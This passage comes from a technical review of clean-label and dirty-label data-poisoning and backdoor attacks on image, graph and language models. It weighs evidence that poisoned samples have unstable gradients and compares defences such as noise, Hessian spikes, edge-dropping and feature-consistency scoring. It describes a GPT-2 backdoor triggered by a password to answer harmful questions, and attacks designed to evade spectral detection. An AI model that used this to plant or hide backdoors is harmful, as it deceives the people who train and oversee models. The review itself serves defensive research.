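Their reasoning starts from gradient matching, the attack of Geiping and colleagues, in which a faint alteration $\delta$ has to bring an image's parameter gradient $g(x)$ close to the target's. With $J$ again standing for the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input, this requires

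$$\max_{0\le s\le 1}\|J(x+s\delta)\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

If a small change to an image changes the gradient a lot, the gradient must be sensitive somewhere between the original image and the poison. But the defender tests only at the poison, and the attacker's optimisation could have passed through the sensitive region and ended where the gradient is stable.

Optimisation even pushes the gradient slightly towards stability. An optimiser that runs to completion stops where small changes to the image no longer improve the match with the target's gradient. For a single poison, this means $J^\top t_\perp = 0$, where $t_\perp$ is the part of the target's gradient perpendicular to the poison's own, so faint noise doesn't affect the match to first order. This doesn't make poisons stable, because the gradient can still change in millions of other directions, and real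 attacks often stop early or hit the limit on pixel changes. But it does mean that an optimised poison doesn't necessarily have an unstable gradient.

To illustrate their reasoning, Liu and colleagues plot the matching loss (one minus the cosine between the image's gradient and the target's) for a single training image as they vary $\delta$ along two random directions. The plot has valleys where the two gradients align well. It shows how the direction of a parameter gradient changes with the input, which is very close to what the stability test would measure, but it doesn't include a clean image for comparison.

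The plot also compares the gradient with the target's rather than with its own starting direction. This is a smaller problem, because angles obey a triangle inequality. If the cosine with the target fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the gradient must have turned by at least 18 degrees, which would give a stability score of 0.95 or lower. The reverse doesn't hold, since a gradient can turn without changing its angle to the target's.

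Not every image has such valleys nearby. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, took 500 gradient-matching poisons and looked for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. When the victim trained a network from scratch, the attack needed only 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images. In transfer learning, where the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network, it needed about 90%. They attribute the difference to the last-layer gradient having far fewer numbers to match. They also suggest that the loss has sharp regions near the images that became effective poisons and is relatively smooth near the rest, but they inferred this from which poisons worked and didn't measure it.

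If they are right, the stability test would stop a from-scratch attack even though it would miss most of the poisons. Its recall would be very low on a benchmark that counts all 500 poisons equally.

If poisons sit at finely tuned points, adding noise should stop them from working. Liu and colleagues tested this on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with alterations of up to 16 brightness levels. The attack succeeded on 75% of them without a defence, and on 0% or 5%, depending on the type of noise, when every training image carried random noise of 32 levels. This is good evidence that noise stops the attack, but weaker evidence that the poisons are finely tuned, because the noise was twice the size of the alterations and may have overwhelmed them even if they weren't.

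Other attacks withstood the defence better. The full defence combines random noise of 16 levels with a fixed perturbation designed not to change the model's predictions. Under this defence, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues still worked 30% of the time, down from 100%. Liu and colleagues also added simulated noise to the Sleeper Agent attack's optimisation. Its success rate against the defence rose from 22% to 31%, but the standard deviations were 8 to 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

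Later work suggests that fragility depends on the attack. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports that adding noise to images and then removing it with a diffusion model makes leading clean-label attacks ineffective. It concludes that these attacks are weak because they don't make full use of the alterations they are allowed, and calls for research on stronger ones. Wang et al. (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, studied clean-label poisons meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. They found that some are more sensitive to Gaussian noise than others, and added a step to remove any poison that remains after the noise.

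Attackers also have a practical reason to avoid poisons that work only under exact conditions, because they rarely know exactly how the victim will train. Geiping et al. and Souri et al. optimised their poisons over randomly cropped and flipped copies so that ordinary data augmentation wouldn't break them. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to recommender systems, choosing poisons that keep working when the victim's weights differ from those of the attacker's own model. The resulting attack loss was visibly smoother across a grid of altered weights. This is smoothness over weights, not inputs, but attackers have the same reason to want poisons that tolerate changes to inputs.

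### High loss around the poison

The evidence that the loss curves sharply around poisons is weaker. Liu and colleagues plotted the training loss around one altered image and a victim model's loss around all the poisons. Both plots show a local region of high loss at the poisons, which flattens when the model trains with noise. They call the region sharp but report no curvature value, and they don't plot clean samples. Loss can be high without curving sharply, since a straight slope with a constant input gradient can reach any height.

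There is also some tension with the earlier paper, in which Yang and colleagues found that effective poisons are not the samples with the highest loss, and that filtering by loss discarded many clean images without eliminating those poisons. The two papers' findings can both be true if a poison has a higher loss than its immediate surroundings but not than the rest of the dataset. This local peak in loss would have to be sharp compared with the peaks around clean samples, which neither paper measured.

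Liu and colleagues also report that the model's output has a very high standard deviation around poisoned examples, and infer from this that the gradient changes a lot. The figure they cite measures how far predictions, rather than gradients, move when noise is added, using ten random points around each sample. Its caption describes results for every training example, so the figure doesn't compare poisons with clean samples.

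### The spike in the input Hessian

A more developed theory of curvature comes from Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*. A trigger $\delta$ is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. If $H$ is the input Hessian, the loss after adding the trigger is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

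If the loss jumps, either its slope or its curvature must be large in the direction of the trigger. When the slope is close to zero, the curvature must account for the whole jump $\Delta L$, which requires an eigenvalue of about $2\Delta L/\|\delta\|^2$ along the trigger.

For example, suppose a backdoored ten-class model gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 when the trigger is present and divides the rest equally. The loss for the true label then rises from nearly zero to about 6.8. If the trigger changes 12 numbers by 0.5 each, the eigenvalue is about 4.5. This isolated large eigenvalue is the spike, and a clean model doesn't have it because the trigger hardly affects its loss.

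The point $x$ in the formula is the clean image, without the trigger, and the loss uses its true label. The argument therefore implies that a backdoored model is sensitive to the trigger direction *at clean images*. This doesn't support the stability test, because it gives no reason to expect more curvature at the poisoned samples, which already contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label.

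The linear model that Granziol and Flynn solve exactly makes the difficulty plain. Their data are random, with half the samples labelled +1 and half −1. The attacker takes samples from the −1 half, amounting to a fraction $\theta$ of the dataset, adds a fixed pattern of strength $\alpha$ to them, and changes their labels to +1. With more samples than input dimensions and almost no regularisation, the model's average output on a new triggered input is

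$$\mu = \frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}$$

For $\alpha = 5$, poisoning 1% of the data gives 0.4 and poisoning 5% gives 1.1, so the effect grows almost linearly at first and then levels off. The weight vector $\beta$ also turns towards the trigger as $\theta$ increases. The input Hessian is $\beta\beta^\top$, and $\beta$ is the eigenvector for its only non-zero eigenvalue. But $\beta$ is a property of the model, so the Hessian is the same for every sample, clean or poisoned. A defender could use it to detect a backdoor and perhaps learn what the trigger looks like, but not to rank the training samples.

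They also analysed the dataset as a whole. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the images outside class 0 and relabelled them as 0. The backdoor worked on 79.8% of the images that both the clean and the poisoned model classified correctly, and the cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer network, the spike vanished at poisoning levels where the attack still worked well. The outline of the trigger was less precise on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and least precise on ImageNet.

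Granziol and Flynn also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to answer harmful questions only when the prompt included a password. The password's first token rose from 37,823rd to 63rd by weight in the top eigenvector, but the highest-ranked token still had about 40 times as much. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to deep networks and covers only poisons that share a signal.

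### Spike size and attack strength

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, extends the theory to kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method used there as an exact model of very wide neural networks. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts by adding up its similarities to the training samples, each with its own weight. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ training samples are poisons with label $y_t$, tightly clustered around a point $\zeta$, and $x_0$ is a triggered test input. With regularisation strength $\lambda$, the poisons shift the prediction at $x_0$ by

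$$\Delta f = k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda + m\,k(\zeta,\zeta)}$$

and produce a curvature spike there of size

$$\Lambda = R\,(\Delta f)^2, \qquad R = \frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\|^2}{k(x_0,\zeta)^2}$$

For a fixed $R$, doubling the effect of the attack quadruples the spike. A weak backdoor therefore has a disproportionately small spike, and may be useful to the attacker even if its spike is too small to distinguish from the curvature of clean data.

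Granziol found a lag of this kind in 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a fixed L-shaped trigger. As the share of poisoned samples grew, the attack began to succeed before the top eigenvector began to resemble the trigger. In some runs the resemblance then faded while the attack kept working, because the trigger pattern had moved to other eigenvectors. A second trigger, which warps the whole image almost imperceptibly, left a visible grid in the top eigenvector with only 0.1% of the data poisoned.

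Other runs penalised long input gradients during training. With 2% of the data poisoned, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut attack success from 82% to 7% and accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times longer at the higher penalty brought attack success back to 71%. Backdoor strength and input sensitivity seem connected, but this experiment controlled the input gradient's length, not its stability.

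Neither theory depends on the trigger being optimised, since a hand-picked pattern of the same size and effect would produce the same spike. Both theories concern dirty-label poisons that share a trigger. Gradient-matching poisons keep their correct labels and each is altered differently, so they don't form the cluster that the 2026 theory assumes.

### The near-clone regime

In a nonlinear model, $R$ can become very small. With the exponential kernel $k = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, $R = r^2/\ell^4$, where $\ell$ is the distance over which similarity fades and $r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the poisons. The poisons create a bump in the prediction, and the slope is zero at the top of the bump, where the prediction is highest. The table uses $\ell = 1$, $y_t = 1$ and $n\lambda = 1$, with nine poisons.

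| Distance $r$ | Shift in prediction | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0080 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.000081 |

The attack in the middle row is stronger than the one in the top row, but its spike is 37 times smaller. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime and describes attacks in it as "provably spectrally undetectable".

The result rules out detectors that look for this spike at a triggered input. The result assumes kernel ridge regression with squared loss and an exponential kernel. The poisons must be nearly identical under the kernel and dominate both the prediction and its slope at $x_0$, and $r$ must be much smaller than $\ell$. For a linear kernel, $R$ doesn't shrink in this way and there is no hidden regime.

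A noise-based stability test escapes this result even within the model, because the spike is only part of the input Hessian. The whole of it is

$$H = \nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + (f-y)\,\nabla^2 f$$

and the proof keeps only the first term. At the top of a bump of height $S$, the slope is zero but the second derivative is not. Scored with the attacker's label, the second term gives a curvature of $S(1-S)/\ell^2$ in every direction. For the nine poisons, $S = 0.9$ and the curvature is 0.09, over ten times the spike in the table's middle row.

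Unfortunately for the defender, clean samples have this curvature too. An isolated clean sample in the same model has $S = 0.5$ and a curvature of 0.25. The poison cluster's input gradient is more stable than the clean sample's in absolute terms, because the model fits nine agreeing samples better than one.

It isn't clear how closely real backdoors satisfy the near-clone condition. Two different photographs with the same sticker are far apart in pixels, so $r$ can be small only if it measures distance between the network's internal features. Granziol appeals to neural collapse, the tendency of fully trained networks to map all samples with the same label to nearly the same features. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoning, the average features of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from those of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced this distance to between 1.1 and 1.8. Without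 a measured $\ell$, we can't tell whether this makes $r$ small enough. Granziol leaves the effect of the deviation to future work.

In feature space, the slope of the kernel also depends on how quickly the features change as the pixels change. If a faint optimised trigger moves the features a long way, they must change quickly somewhere, which could keep the spike visible. But an attacker can also optimise towards the near-clone condition. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes a trigger optimised to send inputs from every class into a compact region of feature space. This reduces the spread of triggered inputs without collapsing them to a point, so the method gets closer to the condition but may not meet it.

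### From curvature to gradient change

Even if a poison sits in a sharply curved region, the defender's score may not detect it. In the kernel model the input gradient is $(f-y)\nabla f$, and a perturbation $\delta$ acting through the spike changes it by $\nabla f\,(\nabla f^\top\delta)$, which is parallel to the gradient. Unless this change is large enough to reverse the gradient, the cosine between the original and perturbed gradients stays exactly 1 however high the spike is, and only a score based on length or variance changes.

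Random noise also dilutes the effect of a single large eigenvalue. If a CIFAR image has one eigenvalue of 10 and 3,071 of 0.5, the large one contributes 100 to the sum of squared eigenvalues and the rest contribute 768 in total. The large eigenvalue therefore raises the score by only 13%, even though it is 20 times as large as each of the others.

### Sharpness in the weights

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, offer what looks like a direct proof that poisoned samples have less stable gradients. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four different backdoors, and all four ended with a larger top eigenvalue in the *weight* Hessian than a clean network. Their theorem concerns the smallest constant $L$ for which

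$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell(x,\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta \ell(x,\theta_2)\| \le L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

holds for all pairs of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, where $\ell$ is the loss on one sample. It states that this constant is larger for poisoned samples than for clean ones. The input $x$ is the same on both sides, so the inequality describes how the gradient changes when the weights move.

The proof uses the loss on a triggered image with its true label. At $\theta_1$ the network has the backdoor and predicts the attacker's class, so the loss and its gradient are large. Karim and colleagues argue that only a few weights carry the backdoor, so a slight shift to $\theta_2$ disables it. The network then predicts the true class again, and the gradient becomes small. The same shift hardly affects the gradient for a clean image.

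This is a plausible account of one pair of weight settings, but $L$ depends on the worst pair, which could be different for clean images. Their purification method, which fine-tunes a model on a little clean data towards a smoother minimum, is consistent with the account. On CIFAR-10 it reduced attack success by an average of 96 percentage points and accuracy by 2.3. But ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success of the BadNets attack from 100% to 7%, so smoothness can't be the only reason fine-tuning removes backdoors.

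Sharpness in the weights doesn't imply sharpness in the inputs. Take a model that predicts $wx$, with loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ and label 1.

| | $x=0.1,\; w=10$ | $x=10,\; w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature in the weight, $x^2$ | 0.01 | 100 |
| Curvature in the input, $w^2$ | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rate at which the parameter gradient changes with the input, $2wx-y$ | 1 | 1 |

Both cases fit the label perfectly. The case with the sharper loss in weight space has the flatter loss in input space, and the parameter gradient is equally sensitive to changes in the input in both.

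The proof would apply to inputs only if slight noise on a triggered image disabled the trigger, as a slight shift in the weights is supposed to. The sample's gradient, computed with the attacker's label, would then jump from small to large. Mild pixel noise is unlikely to disable a yellow-square trigger, which still worked when a real Post-it was photographed on a real sign. It might disable a faint optimised pattern, but that is the same premise the fine-tuning argument relies on, so the proof can't independently support it.

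Researchers don't agree that backdoors make the weight Hessian sharper. Granziol and Flynn argue that slightly altering a small share of the inputs should barely change it. In logistic regression on MNIST, they found that it increased only marginally, while the input Hessian increased much more. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a backdoor must lie in flat directions of the clean loss, because otherwise it would noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy. They confirmed this in a toy model.

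Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of data. Karim and colleagues compute the loss on data that includes triggered images with their true labels, whereas Keenan and colleagues use only trusted clean samples. The loss can be flat for clean images but steep for triggered ones along the same direction in weight space. Keenan and colleagues also report that the loss on anomalous samples tends to vary more than usual when they perturb the weights, which agrees with the purification paper.

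### Curvature around clean samples

Clean samples can also have sharp curvature. In unpoisoned datasets, Garg and colleagues found that the training images with the highest input curvature were rare or mislabelled. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly half of the 100 highest-curvature images were duplicates of another training image with a different label. Using curvature to detect mislabelled images gave an AUROC between 0.84 and 1. A stability test based on input gradients would presumably rank the same images among the least stable.

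A defender could try to lower the curvature of clean samples by changing the scoring model. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* cites earlier work in which adversarial training made the loss less curved with respect to inputs. But a model trained this way might still learn the poison. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the success of gradient matching only from 75% to 60%. The defender would need the poisons to keep their curvature while the clean samples lost theirs, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

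Garg's results may not help with dirty-label poisons, even though these are mislabelled by design. The network has to curve its loss surface to fit one odd image with a wrong label, because the image is an isolated exception. But five hundred stop signs with the same sticker and the same wrong label form a pattern, which the network can learn like any other. Curvature may therefore depend more on how rare a poison is than on how its trigger was made, and an attacker who adds more poisons could make each one look more ordinary.

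## Evidence that poisoned samples are more sensitive to perturbation

Nobody appears to have benchmarked the stability test, so there is no AUROC, recall or score distribution for it, and the claim in *Friendly Noise* about the gradients of poisons remains untested. In several experiments, however, poisoned data or a poisoned model reacted strongly to some perturbation. The researchers perturbed and measured different things, so some of these experiments are better evidence about gradient stability than others.

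### Perturbing the test image

*Delta-Influence* comes closest, because it measures how a parameter gradient changes when someone alters an input. But the input it alters is not a training sample. The defender has noticed one test image that the model gets wrong because of the poisoning, and wants to find the training samples responsible. An influence function estimates how much training sample $i$ contributed to that prediction:

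$$\text{Infl}_i = -\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H_\theta^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_i$ are the parameter gradients of the test image and the training sample, and $H_\theta$ is again the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. The defender then blurs, rotates or recolours the test image, gives it a random label, and computes the influence again. The difference is

$$\Delta\text{Infl}_i = -\,(g'_{\text{test}} - g_{\text{test}})^\top H_\theta^{-1} g_i$$

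The bracketed term is the change in the test image's gradient. The training sample's gradient stays fixed and is used only to determine which way the test image's gradient moved. A stability test would instead perturb the training sample and leave the test image unchanged. *Delta-Influence* doesn't include this experiment, though it would be easy to run with the same software.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 and 50,000 training images, of which 500 were poisoned in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100 (350 for the patch attack). One attack used a hand-picked patch, another used a trained, nearly invisible pattern covering the whole image, and the third used Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. An ablation separated the effect of changing the image from that of changing the label. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the poisoned images.

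| Attack | Dataset | Image changed | Label changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked patch | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Trained pattern | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Hand-picked patch | CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Trained pattern | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-100 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

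The "image changed" column is the only one in which just the input is perturbed. On CIFAR-10, this test separates the hand-picked patch poisons from clean samples fairly well but fails on both optimised attacks, doing worse than guessing on gradient matching. On CIFAR-100, it detects the trained pattern about as well as the patch, so the CIFAR-10 ordering may not be general. Neither dataset gives any sign that optimising the attack makes poisons easier to detect by perturbing the input.

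Changing the label causes most of the change in the gradient, and the formula for the last-layer gradient suggests why. A backdoored model confidently puts the triggered image in the attacker's class, so with that class as the label, the prediction error $p - y$ is close to zero. A random new label makes the error large, which changes the gradient greatly whether or not the pixels are perturbed.

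The full method's low detection rates for gradient matching understate how well it defends against the attack. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 19.4% of the gradient-matching poisons, but removing the flagged samples and retraining cut the attack's success rate to 0%. Removing the other 80.6% of the poisons instead left the success rate at 100%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a small subset of gradient-matching poisons causes nearly all of the attack's effect.

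Another experiment replaced the test image with a known poison from the training set, so the gradient that changed belonged to a poisoned training sample. On CIFAR-100, this method found 84.0% of the poisons, and removing the flagged samples stopped the attack. On CIFAR-10, it found only 8.4%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Even consistent results would not have settled the hypothesis, because the experiment changed the label as well as the image and tested only whether the poison's gradient moved in a direction that identifies other poisons. It did not test whether that gradient moved further than a clean sample's would have, which is what a defender needs to know.

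### Comparing clean images with their altered versions

Liu and colleagues' study of unlearnable images contains the closest published comparison of parameter gradients. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with faint alterations. During training, they measured the cosine similarity between the average gradient of a batch of altered images and that of the same batch without the alterations, using the same labels. They did this for eight ways of making the alterations, five of which appear below.

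| Source of the alteration | Before training | 1st pass | 5th pass | 10th pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on several saved copies of a deep network | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Optimised on one trained deep network | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Optimised on a linear classifier | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Autoregressive process, no model | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Random pattern shared within each class, no model | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

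By the tenth pass, the cosine for all eight methods was between −0.09 and 0.01, which means a barely visible alteration had turned the average gradient by about 90 degrees. Liu and colleagues used this result for a different purpose, to explain why altered images don't stop a model from learning from the clean images beside them. If the two gradients are at right angles, a training step along one barely changes the loss that the other would reduce.

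The result shows that small changes to an image can greatly change the direction of its gradient, but not that random noise around a poison will do the same. The comparison is between a clean image and an altered one, while the stability test would compare the altered image with a slightly noisier copy of itself. As with gradient matching, the sensitive region could lie somewhere between the clean and altered images rather than around the altered one.

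Suppose instead that the gradient turns evenly through 90 degrees on the way from the clean image to the altered one. On a CIFAR image, random noise of the same length as the alteration has only about 1/55 of that length along the alteration's direction. If the gradient responds to that direction alone, the noise turns it by about 1.6 degrees, for a cosine of 0.9996. The noise could turn the gradient further if it is also sensitive in other directions, but the experiment measured only one direction per image.

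The two bottom rows are also a problem for the hypothesis, because nobody optimised those alterations against a model, yet they end up as close to a right angle as the others. All eight alterations give the network an easy signal for the label, and the network learns to use it. By the end of training on the images optimised with a linear classifier, the network correctly classified only 22.4% of the original, unaltered training images. The comparison is therefore between images the network fits and images it mostly gets wrong. It isn't surprising that their gradients have little in common, and in a network with about 11 million weights, two unrelated gradients are nearly at right angles anyway.

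The result depends heavily on the checkpoint. For the alteration in the top row, the same procedure gives a cosine of 0.63 before training, 1.00 during the first pass and −0.05 during the tenth. A defender who scored the data after one pass would conclude that the alteration did not change the gradient's direction. Batch averages are also a poor guide to individual samples, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

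In a separate measurement, Liu and colleagues compared individual gradients without perturbing anything. They took pairs of clean training images from the same class and computed the cosine between their parameter gradients. The class averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 with a normally trained network and from 0.27 to 0.73 with networks trained on altered data. So a scoring model trained on altered data can give even untouched images different gradients, which makes it harder to define a normal clean gradient.

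In the same study, Liu and colleagues measured linearity by how much accuracy a network lost under a one-step attack, but a steeper network would lose more too. With half the training images altered, an attack of one brightness level reduced accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 for a network trained on the clean half alone. If this larger loss means that altered data made the network more linear, its gradients should also be more stable. But the study also found that training on the altered images generally made the network's outputs respond more strongly to changes in the input, in more directions. Steeper class scores increase the curvature in the input Hessian wherever the softmax isn't saturated, which makes gradients less stable. Without a direct measurement, we can't tell which effect is larger.

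### Dropping edges from a graph

The best detection results come from graphs, where the perturbation deletes connections. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation, and a graph neural network predicts a paper's subject partly from the papers linked to it. An attacker can create a backdoor by attaching a few fake nodes, which act as the trigger, to some papers and relabelling those papers as the target class.

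Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, train a model on the poisoned graph, delete each edge with probability 0.5, and check how much the prediction for each node changes. They repeat the deletion $K$ times, usually 10 or 20, and add up the changes:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\; p_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the original prediction for node $i$, $p_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction after the $k$-th round of deletions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The paper calls the total "prediction variance". In this report's terms, it is a measure of output stability, and the method computes no input, parameter or activation gradients when scoring nodes.

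Poisoned nodes scored far higher than clean ones. On Cora, a small citation network, they averaged 12.70 with ten repetitions. Clean nodes with one to three neighbours, which should be the easiest to disturb, averaged between 0.51 and 0.66. The gap was narrower on graphs where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. On Texas, one of these graphs, poisoned nodes averaged 4.10 and clean nodes with few neighbours averaged 0.65 to 1.48.

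To choose a threshold, the defence sorts the nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the attacker's target class. It then goes down the list until it finds two consecutive nodes with other labels, and flags the nodes above that point. The rule requires no clean samples and no estimate of the number of poisoned nodes, but it assumes that the poisoned nodes share one label.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six graphs against three attacks, using 20 repetitions. Precision ranged from 90.3% to 100% and recall from 69.5% to 100%. They state that recall exceeded 80% in every case, but their results include 69.5% for one attack on Flickr, a network of photographs. On the largest graph, OGB-arxiv, the attacker poisoned 565 nodes, and recall ranged from 84.9% to 95.6%. On three additional small graphs with dissimilar neighbours, including Texas, recall ranged from 70% to 90%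 and precision from 70% to 100%.

All three attacks train a generator to produce the triggers, so the poisoned nodes count as trigger-optimised samples. They are much more sensitive than clean nodes, which is the strongest result in favour of the hypothesis. But the experiments don't include a hand-picked trigger for comparison, and the theory behind the method doesn't involve optimisation.

That theory is mostly about clean nodes. The scoring model computes each node's representation from its neighbours and leaves out the node's own features. Dropping edges at random then leaves the representation unchanged on average, because each neighbour is equally likely to disappear. A second theorem limits how far the representation $h'$ in any one round can stray from the average $\mathbb{E}[h]$:

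$$P\big(\|h' - \mathbb{E}[h]\| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2M \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $B$ is the maximum size of each feature, $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and $d$ is the number of neighbours left. The bound sensibly implies that more neighbours make a representation steadier, but it is very loose. With 128 features, $B = \rho = 1$ and seven neighbours, the right-hand side stays above 1 until $t$ exceeds 14, while no representation there can be longer than 11.3. The measured scores of clean nodes with few neighbours are much better evidence that clean nodes are stable.

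For poisoned nodes, the argument is that an edge to the trigger disappears in $K\beta$ rounds on average (10 of 20 here), where $\beta$ is the drop ratio. Each time, the model should stop predicting the attacker's class, though this last step is based on observation and isn't part of the proof.

The method therefore works by removing the trigger, and a calculation supports this reading. With a drop ratio of 0.1 and two repetitions, the chance that a single trigger edge is dropped at least once is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. Recall on OGB-arxiv in that setting was about 17.4%. The defence caught nearly all the poisons it could have caught by cutting off the trigger, and it seems to have caught few or none in any other way.

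An earlier version of the method deleted one edge at a time, and worked when a single edge attached the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues attached each trigger with two edges, deleting either one changed most of the predictions no more than deleting a clean edge did, because the remaining edge kept the backdoor active. So the same poisoned nodes were stable under a small perturbation that left the trigger connected, but unstable under a large one that removed it. Gradient stability as defined here is about small perturbations, so the successful experiment with large perturbations is less relevant than the one that deleted single edges.

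If a perturbation removes the trigger, the parameter gradient should also change greatly. For example, a three-class model might give the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 and split the rest equally. With the attacker's label, the prediction error $p - y$ then has a length of 0.012. Without the trigger, the model might give that class 0.05 and the true class 0.90, which increases the error's length to 1.31, about 107 times as long. For a clean node whose confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the error becomes only five times as long. In the last layer, a stability score based on length would easily separate the poisoned node from the clean one. A score based on cosine similarity would do worse, because the poisoned node's error vector turns by only about 27 degrees. However, a defender could see these differences from the predictions alone, without computing any gradients.

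The OGB-arxiv experiments also show that recall is a poor predictor of the final model's vulnerability to attack. When the defence had found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, deleting their triggers and training normally left an attack success rate of around 80%. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the new model to be less confident in the target class on the flagged nodes. The rate fell to 1.86% because these few examples were enough to teach the model to ignore the triggers the defence had missed.

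### Rotating and distorting images

Work on images had produced a similar idea two years earlier. In 2022, Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, proposed a score called feature consistency towards transformations, or FCT:

$$\Delta(x) = \|f(x) - f(\tau(x))\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the feature extractor of a model trained for a few passes on the poisoned data, and $\tau$ is a rotation followed by an affine transformation (shifting, scaling or shearing the image). Despite the name, a high score means the features are inconsistent. The defence labels the 5% of samples with the highest scores as poisoned and the 20% with the lowest scores as clean, and leaves the rest undecided.

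Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-18, poisoning 10% of the data in each attack. They report nearly 100% precision in most cases, both for the suspected poisons and for the samples judged clean. They then repaired the backdoored model by making it unlearn the suspected poisons and relearn the samples judged clean. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 0.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. When they replaced FCT with a score based on training loss and kept the rest of the method, one of four attacks still succeeded 24.7% of the time, whereas all four stayed below 0.5% with FCT.

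These results depend on how common the poisons are. If 10% of the data is poisoned, a rule that flags 5% of samples can catch at most half the poisons. If 1% is poisoned, the same rule has a precision of only 20% even when every poison ranks above every clean sample. The figure for the clean group is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a random selection would have been 90% clean.

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) are more critical of the method in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*. They group it with defences that separate the data only roughly, as a step towards training a safe model, and write that such methods often make large errors when used to identify poisons. They also object that the user has to set a threshold by hand. The method could make such errors and still have near-perfect precision in the top 5%, because a score can rank the most obvious poisons first and still mix up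 the others with clean samples. That would be good enough for unlearning a backdoor but not for cleaning a dataset.

Chen and colleagues explain the sensitivity by overfitting to the trigger. Poisoned images show different objects but share a trigger, so the network represents them mainly by the trigger and clusters them together. Transforming the images breaks up the cluster, and each image's representation moves close to those of clean images from its original class. This explanation doesn't require an optimised trigger either. Their defence worked on hand-picked patterns, including a plain patch and a faint sinusoidal stripe, and they attribute its success to a property shared by all the attacks they tried.

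FCT has a closer mathematical link to gradient stability than the graph score does, because feature stability is one of the two factors in the last-layer cosine. If a transformation moves an image's features from one class's cluster to another's, both factors will probably fall. But FCT measures squared distance, which also grows when a feature vector gets longer without changing direction, and a long vector can move further than a short one while turning less. Rotation also changes most of the pixels in a photograph, so the result doesn't measure how steeply the gradient changes close to the original image.

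As in the graph experiments, the perturbation seems to work because it breaks the trigger. When a perturbation leaves the trigger intact, poisoned samples can be less sensitive than clean ones. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) found that noise rarely changes the prediction when a working trigger is present, and *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites work in which backdoored images took more adversarial steps than clean ones to change class.

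### Sensitive models and sensitive samples

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use a small component called a projector to translate an image encoder's output into a form that a language model can use. Developers often fine-tune only the projector. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a clean projector with three backdoored ones in LLaVA-1.5, on image captioning and visual question answering. For each clean sample, they searched for the small change to the projector's *weights* that raised the loss most. As they allowed larger changes, the loss rose more in the backdoored projectors than in the clean one, an effect they call projection fragility.

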